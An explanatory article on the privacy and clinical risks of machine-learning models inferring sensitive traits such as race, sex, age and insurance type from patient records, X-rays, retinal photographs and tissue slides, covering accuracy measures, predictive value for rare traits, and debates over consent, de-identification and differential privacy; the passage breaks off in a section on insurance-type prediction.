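# Risks from what AI infers from patient data: sensitive traits and unverified clinical associations

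## What AI can learn from patient records and how it is measured

Machine-learning models trained on patient records can produce information that nobody entered in those records. This information may concern one patient, such as a diagnosis the patient never disclosed, or it may be general, such as a new link between a laboratory result and a disease. Hospitals and researchers want both kinds, mostly for good reasons. Either kind can cause harm if it is wrong, and accurate information about one patient can also cause harm.

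A model can estimate a patient's type of health insurance better than chance from a chest X-ray in which a radiologist finds no pneumonia, fracture, enlarged heart or other abnormality. *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types* (Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues, 2026) showed this with two large American image collections. Insurance type is a rough stand-in for income in the United States, and radiologists don't look for it in X-rays.

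An inference is an estimate, like this one, of something about a person that was not in the data the model received. Inferences matter most when they concern sensitive traits, which are characteristics whose disclosure can harm someone, such as HIV status, addiction, mental illness, pregnancy, race or poverty.

### What a record holds

Patient records mix several formats. *Generative Foundation Model for Structured and Unstructured Electronic Health Records* (2025) lists structured elements (demographics, vital signs, laboratory results, codes), free-text clinical notes and other types of data. Codes are short standard labels for diagnoses, drugs and procedures. Notes contain details missing from the codes, such as a remark about a divorce or a suspicion the doctor preferred not to code. Records can also include images, such as X-rays, scans and microscope pictures of tissue. Some include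 signals, which are measurements over time, such as an electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical activity.

Epic, an American company that sells record-keeping software to hospitals, pools de-identified patient records (those without names and other listed identifiers) in a database called Cosmos. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) reports that Cosmos covers more than 300 million patients and 16.3 billion encounters from 310 health systems. The database includes diagnoses and prescriptions, as well as genomic variants, patients' own reports of their health, and data on their social circumstances.

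Records also reflect how the hospital works. *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture Using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables* describes models trained on 17,587 radiographs to recognise a fracture, five patient traits and 14 features of the hospital's process. The models could predict all 20 from the image, and they identified the make of scanner almost perfectly. If poorer patients in a city mostly went to one emergency department with one old scanner, identifying that scanner would indicate that a patient was more likely to be poor.

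### From record to prediction

Developers usually train such a model on many examples labeled with the correct answers. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2020) describes this process for a network with two parts. A large encoder turns each X-ray into 1,024 numbers, and a small last layer computes a weighted sum of those numbers and converts it into a probability. During training, a procedure repeatedly adjusts both parts to shrink the gap between the probability and the true label. The researchers then test the model on patients whose images it has never processed.

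The label in this procedure can be something other than a disease. Jabbour and colleagues kept the same images but changed the label, and the network learned to recognise a patient's sex, obesity or pacemaker very well. Turning a diagnostic tool into one that infers a personal trait can therefore require only retraining it with a different label.

The encoder converts an image, note or record into a list of numbers called an embedding, which can be reused for new tasks. Jabbour and colleagues trained an encoder to detect pneumonia, froze it, and then trained only the last layer, a few thousand adjustable values, to detect heart failure. Anyone who has the embeddings and some labels for another target can try to predict it the same way, even if the encoder's developers never intended that use.

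Foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks, take reuse much further. Their practical appeal, according to *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026), is that they greatly reduce the need for hand-labelled examples. Epic's Comet models apply this approach to coded records. Waxler and colleagues arranged 115 billion medical events from 118 million patients in order of time and trained the models to predict the next event, such as a diagnosis, a drug order, a laboratory result or the passage of some weeks. For a new patient, Comet generates many possible continuations of the history so far. If a stroke occurs in 5 of 25 simulated futures, the estimated risk is 20%.

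The researchers tested this on 78 tasks without training Comet specifically for any of them. Comet generally matched or beat models built for a single task, but it did worse than they did at predicting outcomes for patients treated for high cholesterol. One task was to predict alcohol withdrawal in people with alcohol use disorder. Previously, someone had to collect labels for a sensitive trait before a model could infer it. That barrier is now much lower, because a user could ask Comet about any event in its vocabulary.

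### Inferences about a person and claims about a group

The same model often produces both inferences about individuals and general claims. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi-2M, a model trained on the health histories of some 400,000 participants in the British research cohort UK Biobank. It estimates a person's future rates of more than 1,000 diseases. Researchers can also examine its inner workings to see which diseases tend to occur together and how long one of them continues to affect the risk of another. *Bayesian Framework Integrates Health Records and Genetics to Predict Risk* (2026), a news report from ASCO AI in Oncology, describes a more recent model intended both to predict disease and to enable genetic discovery.

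People check inferences about individual patients and general claims in different ways. An inference is right or wrong about a particular person, and a blood test or a frank conversation will often settle it. A general claim starts as an association, a statistical link between two things in a dataset, which may not be causal or hold in other data. No individual patient can refute a general claim, so testing it takes other datasets or, better, a trial.

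Success at one does not guarantee success at the other. A model can infer insurance type from an X-ray, although no one thinks the type of insurance itself affects the lungs. A disease can also follow well-established patterns across a population but remain hard to predict for one person. For example, Delphi-2M's estimates for asthma stay close to the average for the patient's age and sex.

### Four routes to harm

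The most familiar danger is that a sensitive trait is exposed. A model may correctly infer that a patient is pregnant or has an addiction, and the result may reach someone the patient would not have told, such as an employer, insurer or relative.

Wrong inferences can also harm patients. If a model flags an addiction that a patient does not have, the flag can influence how the next doctor interprets a complaint of pain. Prochaska and Alfandre (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, ethics, and hospital medicine*, warn that doctors may come to rely too heavily on AI recommendations, particularly when a system presents a single answer without showing how probable the alternatives were. More accurate models reduce this harm but expose more of the sensitive traits that patients do have, so they are not necessarily safer.

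A trait that a model infers can harm a patient even if nobody extracts it from the model. If a diagnosis model infers sex or poverty and relies on it, the trait becomes a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the answer in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease. Jabbour and colleagues deliberately trained a model on data in which sex and heart failure coincided completely, and it diagnosed heart failure much less well on data without that pattern. Hospital data are rarely so skewed, but *CheXclusion* (2020) found that X-ray models performed worst for patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. Hidden use of a trait could produce that result, but so could other problems, such as having fewer Medicaid patients to learn from.

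A false general claim can change how patients are treated. For example, patients on a certain drug may live longer only because doctors prescribe it to healthier patients. If a model infers from their records that the drug extends life and a guideline adopts that claim, the error affects patients whose data the model never used, and privacy rules would not protect them.

### Measuring accuracy

Most studies in this field report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) explains it as the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with the trait than to a randomly chosen person without it. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.0. The best insurance model scored about 0.70, so it would rank roughly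 70 of 100 such pairs correctly.

The AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients by predicted risk. Dividing every predicted probability by 100 would leave it unchanged, even though patients at very high risk would then receive estimates of 1% or less. Calibration is a separate property that describes whether, for example, about 20% of patients given a 20% risk have the predicted outcome. Van Calster and colleagues also reject the idea that a particular AUROC value shows a model is useful, because the AUROC doesn't account for the consequences of mistakes.

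*The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* (Parodi, Verda and colleagues, 2022) shows that, with two groups of equal size, the AUROC is higher than the share of people a test classifies correctly, even at the best possible cut-off. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, an AUROC of 0.70 corresponds to about 64% classified correctly.

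A score is hard to interpret without a baseline. Jabbour and colleagues inferred Medicaid coverage from X-rays with an AUROC of 0.70, then found that the patient's age alone also gave 0.70. The network may have done little more than estimate age. Partly for this reason, Chen and colleagues excluded patients aged 65 and over, who qualify for public insurance by age. For coded records, Rajamohan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models for Clinical Records at Health System Scale*, point out that scores rise when a model gets credit for "predicting" a diagnosis that the patient already has on file.

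To act on a score, someone has to choose a cut-off and flag everyone above it. Sensitivity is the share of people with the trait whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of people without the trait whom it does not flag. Raising the cut-off lowers sensitivity and raises specificity. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a prostate cancer test in 2,162 men. At a low cut-off, the test had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 16%. At a higher cut-off, sensitivity was 72% and specificity was 57%.

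Van Calster and colleagues argue that medical consequences should decide the cut-off above which a model flags a patient. For a model of ovarian cancer, doctors often operate more extensively once the estimated risk reaches 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. This approach depends on a correct flag helping the patient. It does not carry over when the danger is exposing a sensitive trait, because a correct flag then causes the harm.

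### Why most flags for a rare trait are wrong

A person who has been flagged will want to know something else: given the flag, how likely is the trait? The answer is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who really have it. It depends on sensitivity and specificity and also on prevalence, the share of the whole population with the trait:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

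Consider a model with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity that is used on 10,000 people to detect a trait that 1% of people have. On the bell-curve assumption above, its AUROC would be about 0.88, which would count as good in most papers.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the trait | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Do not have it | 1,980 | 7,920 | 9,900 |
| Total | 2,060 | 7,940 | 10,000 |

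Of the 2,060 flags, 80 (3.9%) are correct. The share is this low because 99 people lack the trait for each person who has it. The model wrongly flags only a fifth of the people without the trait, but they far outnumber the four fifths it correctly flags among people with it. If 10% of people had the trait, 31% of the same model's flags would be correct.

A flagged person is almost four times as likely as the average person to have the trait. That may make the flags useful to an advertiser or an insurer sorting thousands of people, but the 1,980 people flagged wrongly bear the consequences.

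Doctors often overlook the effect of prevalence. In *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026) gave 30 physicians eight problems of this kind. Between 57% and 93% answered wrongly, depending on the problem, including 80% on the one about HIV. The sample is small, and the problems used percentages, which people find harder than head counts like those in the table, but earlier studies with more doctors found similar results. A clinician who mistakes a 4% chance for 80% can harm a patient by acting on a wrong label.

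### Early diagnosis is inference too

The ability to infer information that nobody recorded also makes these models attractive to medicine. Van Calster and colleagues mention one that predicts atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, from ECGs taken while the heart was beating normally. According to UIC Today's *AI model enables earlier detection of diabetes through chest X-rays*, a model can detect warning signs of type 2 diabetes in routine X-rays of patients whom the usual screening guidelines would miss. Technically, both models do the same thing as one that infers insurance type.

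A patient flagged for diabetes can take a blood test for HbA1c, a marker of average blood sugar, which Shmatko and colleagues found predicted diabetes better than Delphi-2M did. A false alarm then leads to a needle prick and some worry, so a low positive predictive value is tolerable. There is usually no such test for a history of abuse or an abortion years ago. Only the patient can confirm it, and asking reveals that someone already suspects it.

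## Why consent and the removal of names do not prevent inference

Hospitals and researchers protect patient data mainly by asking permission to use a record or by removing the patient's name from it. Both measures apply to an existing record. But AI can infer information that was never in that record, usually by drawing on other people's records, so both measures protect patients less than they appear to.

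### Agreeing to a result nobody foresaw

Consent means little unless the patient knows roughly what she is agreeing to. Barocas and Nissenbaum argue in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* (Communications of the ACM, 2014) that organisations cannot give proper notice of how they will use large collections of data, because many of the uses are discovered only later. A patient who had a chest X-ray twenty years ago could not have refused to let it be used to estimate her insurance type, because nobody knew then that this was possible.

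Longer consent forms would not solve this, because a complete notice would confuse even sophisticated readers. A notice short enough to read leaves out the details that matter.

The argument works well against relying on a single consent form signed at admission, but it does not rule out asking patients again when someone thinks of a new use. In practice, hospitals often don't ask at all. Prochaska and Alfandre point out that health systems already build decision-support tools into their record software without patients' consent, and they think AI tools will probably be introduced the same way.

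### When other people agree

Refusing consent may not prevent inference either. Barocas and Nissenbaum describe how Target, an American retailer, tried to find out which customers were pregnant. Some had told the company by signing up for its baby shower registry. Analysts identified what set these women's purchases apart, then looked for the same pattern among other customers. Barocas and Nissenbaum call this a "tyranny of the minority" because the few who disclose something determine what a company can infer about the rest.

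In *Predictive privacy*, Mühlhoff (2023) proposes a new kind of privacy, which is violated when someone predicts personal information about a person, without their knowledge or against their will, in a way that could lead to unequal treatment. Even if only a small percentage of Facebook's more than two billion users state their sexual orientation, they provide several million training examples, and a model can then estimate the orientation of users who deliberately left the field blank. An applicant who loses a job over a predicted disposition to depression has suffered a violation whether or not the prediction is right.

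This argument assumes that the people who consent resemble those who refuse. Barocas and Nissenbaum accept that an individual's refusal loses its value only as the consenting group approaches a representative sample. If people with a stigmatised illness refuse more often than others, a model will have fewer examples of the illness and may recognise it less well. Refusal can therefore protect people when enough similar people also refuse, which no patient can arrange alone.

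Inference also requires data about the person who refused. Someone who never uses Facebook gives it few such clues, but patients can hardly get treatment without producing a record.

Consent could still limit some inferences, because training a model and applying it to a named patient are separate acts. A hospital could ask a patient before running an addiction model on her record, even though the model learned the pattern from other patients' records. Mühlhoff would accept consent as a legal basis only where the consequences fall on the consenting person alone. Public debate would then decide which uses of anonymous mass data are acceptable, probably including health research. That would protect people who refused, but it would take the decision away from patients who would gladly have agreed.

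### Broad, dynamic and meta-consent

*Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024) describes several alternatives that ethicists have proposed to signing a consent form once. With broad consent, a patient agrees to a wide range of loosely specified future uses. Dynamic consent lets patients change their choices at any time through an online platform. With meta-consent, patients decide how they want to be asked. For example, a patient might give blanket permission for cancer research but require a specific request for psychiatric research.

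Patients who give broad consent accept that the future uses of their data are unknown, but this doesn't mean they agree to every result of those uses. A heart study well within the scope of that consent could reveal a patient's alcohol problem.

Dynamic consent is the best answer to unforeseen uses because researchers can ask patients to consent to each new question. But researchers have to notice that a question is new, and this is easier to miss when they can answer it with a model like Epic's Comet without starting a new project. Withdrawing consent later also has limited effect, because removing one record barely changes a pattern learned from millions.

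Meta-consent sorts uses of data by their stated purpose, but AI can easily infer things unrelated to that purpose, as when it infers from a chest X-ray how a patient pays for care. All three consent models give patients more control over their own records, but they don't help a patient whose trait AI infers from the records of people who consented.

### Records without names

De-identification addresses the risk that someone will work out which patient a record describes. In the 1990s, Massachusetts released hospital data on about 135,000 state employees and their dependents without names, addresses or social security numbers. The researcher Latanya Sweeney still found the governor's record by matching the data with public voter registrations.

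People can sometimes infer a patient's illness without finding the patient's record. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, imagine a nameless list of one day's diagnoses at an urgent care centre. Anyone who knows that a neighbour went there that day can narrow the neighbour's illness down to a few possibilities. Researchers have also measured how much models can still learn from redacted notes.

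Better redaction would reduce these problems but would not stop inference. A model can learn to predict addiction from labelled records without names. Epic trained Comet on de-identified records, but a hospital can apply it to a named patient. As Mühlhoff points out, anonymous training data protects the people in the data but not the person the prediction is about.

### Differential privacy and the smoker

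Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what an analysis reveals. Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, defines it for a randomised procedure K that takes a database and produces an output. Let D and D′ be two databases that are identical except that one contains an extra person. K is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

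Pr[K(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[K(D′) ∈ S]

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. If ε is 0.1, exp(ε) is about 1.105, so adding one person's record can make any outcome at most about 10.5% more likely. Suppose an insurer consults the database and would have a 5% chance of refusing a woman cover if her record were absent. Including her record could raise that chance to about 5.5% at most.

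An example from Dwork and Roth shows what differential privacy prevents. Someone asks a database how many people in it carry the sickle cell trait, and then how many people not named X carry it. If the answers are 412 and 411, X is a carrier. A differentially private system adds random noise to each answer. With ε at 0.1, a standard method adds or subtracts about 10 from a count on average, so the answers might be 405 and 418. A researcher can still learn that roughly 400 people carry the trait, but can learn almost nothing about X from the difference between the answers. The privacy losses from successive questions add up, so a system that answers too many questions too accurately will eventually expose people.

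In Dwork's best-known example, a study finds that smoking causes cancer, and the insurance premiums of a smoker called Mary rise. This happens whether or not her data were in the study, because the insurer needs only the finding and the fact that she smokes. Differential privacy limits the harm that comes from taking part in a study. It does not prevent harm from the study's findings, and Dwork did not intend it to. The finding may also benefit Mary by persuading her to stop smoking.

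A stricter definition would count anything an attacker learns about Mary from the study as a loss of privacy. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) points out that every general discovery would then be a violation, including the link between smoking and cancer. Dwork traces the problem to a deeper difference from cryptography, where a code can inform the recipient of a message without informing an eavesdropper. In data analysis the recipient and the eavesdropper are the same party, so an insurer can learn whatever a researcher learns from the results.

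Kenny and colleagues used names, addresses and US census data to predict the ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina. Their predictions were about as accurate with differentially private census data as with the data from 2010, and they took this as a sign that the protection might be inadequate. Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021) replied in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* that the system had worked as intended, because it let people learn how surname, neighbourhood and ethnicity are related without exposing any respondent's answers.

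Both sides agree that the inference was still possible, but they disagree about whether it breaches privacy. Bun and colleagues argue that such a prediction is not really about the individual, since it changes if she moves house. That describes the model fairly, but it is less convincing once an insurer applies the result to a particular woman and charges her more. Mühlhoff calls this move from a statement about a population to a prediction about one person the "prediction gap". But if every such prediction were a violation, a doctor who used the study to warn a smoker would be violating the smoker's privacy.

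### Emergent medical data

Mary's insurer started from a fact clearly related to her health. *Emergent Medical Data* (Marks, 2021) discusses health information that AI infers from data with no apparent connection to health, such as purchases, locations and social media posts. It describes a study in which researchers at the University of Pennsylvania linked the Facebook posts of 999 consenting patients to their medical records. Religious words such as "pray" were associated with diabetes, and hostile language with substance use disorders. Anyone with access to other people's posts could then look for the same patterns in them.

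Marks contrasts emergent data with traditional medical data, which patients give voluntarily to professionals they trust and which trained staff collect using validated tests. Companies produce emergent data largely without people's knowledge, often with little or no scientific validation, and the errors can be serious. Facebook, for example, has sent the police to the homes of users whom its system classified as at risk of suicide.

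Marks also applies the idea to hospital records, which technology companies store and can analyse, but it fits them only in part. An X-ray is clearly related to health, so inferring diabetes from one is not emergent in the strict sense. Inferring a patient's insurance type from an X-ray is surprising, but insurance type is not health information. In hospital records, the closest equivalent to a Facebook post may be a trace of hospital routine, such as the make of scanner.

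The concern about consent applies more closely to X-rays. The patient shared hers voluntarily, but to have her lungs checked. She can leave Facebook more easily than she can refuse a scan when she is coughing blood. However, a clinician owes her confidentiality and can compare a surprising result with the rest of her record, which an advertiser has little reason to do.

### Contextual integrity and the right not to know

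Marks suggests that mining such data may breach contextual integrity. In Helen Nissenbaum's theory of that name, privacy depends on whether information moves according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. A doctor who tells a specialist about a patient's miscarriage follows those norms, but telling the patient's employer would break them, even if the patient had signed a form that allowed it.

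The theory explains why the same estimate of diabetes risk can be welcome in a clinic and objectionable at an insurance company. It gives less guidance on whether anyone should make the estimate at all. The patient never shared the inferred trait, so there may be no established norm for handling it. Norms also change. Marks warns that technology companies are getting people used to constant surveillance. As people come to expect less privacy, a standard based on their expectations will protect them less.

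Some patients do not want certain information about their own health, and the right not to know is the claim that they may decline it. Many people with a parent who has Huntington's disease, an incurable inherited brain disorder, choose not to take the genetic test. A model that estimated such risks from routine records could take that choice away if patients were told the results.

The right is awkward to exercise. Asking a patient whether she wants to hear what a model found about dementia already suggests that it found something, so the doctor has to ask before anyone runs the model. A model like Delphi-2M also covers too many diseases for patients to decide about each one. They would have to choose by category, for example asking to hear only about conditions that doctors can treat, and meta-consent would suit this well. Even then, anyone else who can open the patient's record could still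 see the findings she chose not to hear.

### A right to reasonable inferences

Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019), in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, propose requiring organisations to justify the high-risk inferences they draw before using them at scale. An organisation would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference and why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose, and show that its data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. People could later challenge inferences that failed these standards.

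If a hospital used the model that predicts insurance type from X-rays to decide which patients must pay a deposit, that use would probably be unacceptable, however accurate the model was. A researcher could much more easily justify using the same model to check whether a diagnostic tool works worse for poor patients. A consent form for "data analysis" could cover both uses.

Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposal is unclear about which inferences count as high-risk. In their introduction, they include inferences that invade privacy or damage reputation, *or* that are hard to verify but are used in important decisions. Later they join the two conditions with "and". An inference that someone has HIV is highly invasive, but a blood test can verify it, so the second version might leave it out.

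Mühlhoff objects that protection against inaccurate predictions is not enough, because an insurer can also do harm by correctly predicting who will fall ill. The objection is right about accuracy but somewhat unfair to the proposal, which also requires an acceptable purpose. A more practical difficulty is that a patient who challenges an inference about abuse or an abortion has to discuss what she wanted to keep private.

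### Doctors have always inferred

Doctors often infer things that patients have not told them, and it would be strange to call this a violation of privacy. In *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, Mainz (2022) defends the principle that someone who obtains information legitimately may infer anything from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. In Mainz's example, Smith tells his friend Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis. Smith doesn't realise that this means his kidneys are failing, and he would rather Tom did not know. Tom works it out at once, but he does not seem to have done anything wrong.

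The philosophers Rumbold and Wilson disagree. They imagine Annabel, an actress who posts her DNA online to support research. A geneticist infers from it that she has a rare disorder and tells the newspapers. Rumbold and Wilson think this violates her privacy, because she never intended to reveal the disorder. They accept that their view implies Sherlock Holmes would infringe her rights merely by trying to deduce the disorder from her stories at a party. Mainz replies that people would then have to avoid learning ordinary facts. If a neighbour's pickup truck predicts how he votes, one might have to avoid hearing him talk about the truck.

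Mainz is persuasive about inferences that a person makes privately, but the principle covers less of medicine than it first appears to. It applies only to information that someone obtained legitimately, and a patient who shares a record for treatment has not obviously shared it for other uses. Mainz also assumes that the inference is correct. Dialysis is close to proof of kidney failure, but most flags for a rare trait are wrong. Annabel's main complaint is surely about the newspapers, and she could make it even if the geneticist was free to draw the conclusion.

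Mühlhoff accepts that doctors, bank advisers and recruiters made such guesses long before AI, but an organisation can now apply a model to millions of people at almost no extra cost. This scale increases both the harm from bad uses and the benefit from good ones, so it does not by itself determine whether the models do more harm than good.

Withholding an inference can also hurt people. Valproate, an epilepsy drug, can cause birth defects. If a model detects a likely pregnancy and the hospital suppresses the result to protect the patient's privacy, her doctor may prescribe the drug and harm the child. The doctor could have checked the result with a simple test, during a conversation they should have had with her anyway. An employer would have no such reason to know about the pregnancy.

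People who review a proposed use can distinguish between these two recipients, even though consent and anonymity do not. Barocas and Nissenbaum note that medical studies already have this kind of review, in which a board judges whether the likely value justifies the risks before any patient is offered a consent form. A board could weigh the harm of withholding an inference in the same way, but it may never review a tool that a hospital installs as part of routine care.

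## Experiments that read personal traits from scans and tissue slides

A model can infer a good deal about a patient from a chest X-ray alone, even with the name removed. Since 2017, researchers have trained models to infer sex, age, race and insurance type from photographs of the eye, X-rays, ultrasound videos, brain scans and tissue slides. Doctors can't identify several of these traits from the same images. Researchers have had much less success explaining how the models do it.

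### Sex from photographs of the eye

Clinics photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to check for damage from diabetes. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) asked whether the same photographs could show a patient's risk of heart disease. They trained a neural network on images from 284,335 patients, then tested it on 12,026 other participants in UK Biobank and 999 patients of EyePACS, an American screening service for diabetic eye disease.

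The network inferred sex with an AUROC of 0.97 in both groups, which surprised people because nobody had thought these photographs showed a person's sex. Its estimates of age in UK Biobank were off by 3.3 years on average, compared with 7.1 years for guessing the average age. It was less accurate on other traits, with an AUROC of 0.71 for current smoking. Its estimates of HbA1c, the marker of blood sugar, were off by 1.39 percentage points, not much better than the 1.67 points for guessing the average.

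The team also trained smaller networks to highlight the parts of a photograph that mattered for each prediction. Eye doctors examined the highlighted images without knowing which trait was being predicted. For sex, the highlights fell mainly on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and for smoking they fell on the blood vessels. Anatomists could look for differences in these areas. But the smaller networks were weaker than the one that scored 0.97, which may rely on different features.

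### Race from X-rays

Unlike sex, which corresponds to known differences between bodies, race is a social category, and radiologists generally assumed they could not tell it from a scan. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) tested whether a model could. They trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race using three collections of chest X-rays, which came from Boston (MIMIC-CXR), Stanford (CheXpert) and Emory University in Atlanta and covered about 209,000 patients in total.

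The networks distinguished Asian, Black and White patients from everyone else with AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.99. On X-rays from the other two collections, the AUROCs were still 0.91 to 0.98, which suggests that the networks had not merely learned patterns specific to one hospital. Other networks distinguished Black patients from White patients in chest CT scans, mammograms, and X-rays of the neck and hand. Jabbour and colleagues had earlier reached an AUROC of only 0.66 for race, but they had X-rays from 1,296 patients, and the uncertainty range was wide, from 0.54 to 0.79.

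*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) found that a foundation model for chest X-rays captured significantly more demographic information, including race, than radiologists could read.

### Damaging the images to find the signal

Gichoya and colleagues then altered the X-rays in many ways to find out which part of the picture the networks needed. One filter removed fine detail, and another removed broad shapes but kept fine texture. Networks trained on either version still inferred race well, even when the second filter left images that the radiologists on the team could no longer recognise as X-rays.

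Shrinking the images had little effect on performance until they were smaller than 160 by 160 pixels, and performance was better than chance even at 4 by 4 pixels. Bone density differs on average between Black and White Americans, so the team dimmed the brightest pixels, which mostly show bone. The AUROC for identifying Black patients in the Boston data was still 0.96.

*Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, reports a test that divided each X-ray into nine squares. When the researchers blanked out any one square, the AUROC for telling White patients from others stayed at 0.90 or 0.91. When they kept only one square, the AUROC was 0.81 to 0.88 for the upper six squares and fell to 0.60 for the bottom centre square.

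Noise and blurring lowered the AUROC more, to 0.74–0.80 and 0.64–0.72 respectively. In those two tests the researchers altered only the test images, so part of the drop may come from giving the networks a kind of image they had never trained on.

These experiments show that cropping the image or covering one organ does not remove the signal. They are weaker evidence about its cause, because a difference in body composition or in how a technician set the exposure would affect the whole image.

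The team also tried to predict race without images, using possible proxies. Body-mass index alone gave an AUROC of 0.55, and recorded diagnoses gave at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together gave 0.65. These are all far below 0.98, but a recorded diagnosis is a crude summary. A network can detect how enlarged a heart is, while the record may show only whether it is enlarged.

One result suggests that disease matters more than this. When the researchers trained a network on data in which every racial group had the same mix of diseases, the AUROC fell to 0.75. Some of that fall could be due to having less training data, since balancing a dataset usually means discarding many images. Among X-rays with no recorded abnormality, where disease should help least, the AUROCs were still 0.91 to 0.95.

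### 1.3 million tissue slides

Pathologists diagnose many diseases by examining thin, stained slices of tissue under a microscope. In *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026) searched for personal traits in 1.3 million slides from across the Mount Sinai hospital system in New York. The slides came from 257,322 patients and covered 25 organs.

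A foundation model converted each tile of a slide into an embedding of 384 numbers. A second network then combined the tiles from one patient's case and estimated sex, one of six age bands, or one of five racial and ethnic groups. The team trained a separate network for each organ and trait. They did not estimate sex from the breast, the placenta or organs that only one sex has, which left 69 combinations of organ and trait. For age and race, the AUROC is the average from comparing each group with all the others.

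The mean AUROC across organs was 0.828 for sex, 0.733 for age group and 0.662 for race, but results varied widely by organ. Sex was easiest to infer from the stomach (0.970) and the colon and rectum (0.965), age from breast tissue (0.882), and race from skin (0.793). The pancreas was worst for all three traits, with AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.59. It also had the fewest cases, 925, so the network may have had too few examples. The AUROC for race also varied by group, from 0.753 for Black patients to 0.619 for Hispanic patients and 0.538 for those recorded as "Other", which is close to guessing.

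The researchers then tested two mundane explanations: the networks might have relied on some groups being more common in the data, or they might have detected diseases that are more common in some groups.

| Mean AUROC | Sex | Age group | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.828 | 0.733 | 0.662 |
| Training with groups balanced | 0.822 | 0.726 | 0.644 |
| Training in random sets, groups balanced | 0.702 | 0.670 | 0.607 |
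| Training in sets with similar diagnoses, groups balanced | 0.697 | 0.653 | 0.594 |

Balancing the groups made little difference, although the score for race fell in all 25 organs. To check the role of disease, the team first kept the ordinary networks and compared patients only with others whose pathology reports described similar diagnoses. This lowered the mean AUROC by 0.010 for sex, 0.022 for age and 0.012 for race.

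They then trained new networks on small sets of cases with similar diagnoses, each set containing one case from each demographic group. These networks' scores, in the last row of the table, are much lower than those in the first row, but scores fell almost as far when the researchers formed the sets at random. Most of the drop therefore came from the new training method, which also changed how many cases the network saw in each round. Matching the diagnoses lowered the scores by only a further 0.005 to 0.017, so the overall drop doesn't show that disease explains much of the signal.

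Even in the last row, some scores stayed well above chance, at 0.865 for sex from the stomach, 0.816 for age from the breast and 0.728 for race from skin. The team used a language model, GPT-6 Astra, to search the literature for possible reasons, but tested none of them. The milk-producing lobules in breast tissue shrink with age. In skin, pigment is an obvious candidate, but doctors may also take biopsies from different parts of the body, or for different complaints, depending on the patient's racial group.

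Mount Sinai stains and scans its slides centrally, so differences between laboratories are unlikely to explain the results. But because all the slides come from Mount Sinai, nobody yet knows whether the networks would work elsewhere. The age scores may be slightly too high because the team divided the age data by case, not by patient, so some people could have had one case in the training data and another in the test data.

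### Traits in embeddings

The foundation model in the Mount Sinai study only converted tiles into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and the researchers did not adapt it to any of the three traits. The traits could still be recovered from the embeddings. This matters because hospitals may share embeddings instead of scans, believing that they are safer.

Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Privacy Risks in Foundation Model Representations of Brain MRI*, tested five publicly available encoders on brain scans from two studies of Alzheimer's disease, with 150 and 69 participants. They trained a simple classifier on the embeddings of some participants' scans and used it to infer the recorded sex of the others. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy for women and the accuracy for men, ranged from 68% to 91% in the larger study and from 69% to 95% in the smaller one.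 Guessing would give 50%. One encoder had been trained only on everyday photographs, and the classifier still reached 79% and 87% using its embeddings.

The researchers tested only for sex, which is seldom secret. They could also use the same embeddings to match different scans of one person. The encoder that revealed least about sex was the best for matching scans, so a hospital that checks for only one of these leaks may miss the other.

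Embeddings can also retain information about race. Banerjee and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a network that detects disease in chest X-rays, and it inferred race with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.86, depending on the group. *Drop the shortcuts* (2024) found that some networks can use such information to make a diagnosis, but its presence in a network doesn't show that the network uses it that way.

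### Insurance type from normal X-rays

The finding that a model can infer insurance type from a chest X-ray needs careful scrutiny, because insurance type is not a property of the body. Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues excluded abnormal X-rays, patients aged 65 and over, side views, and images that showed a medical device, which left 36,255 images from Boston and 6,261 from Stanford.

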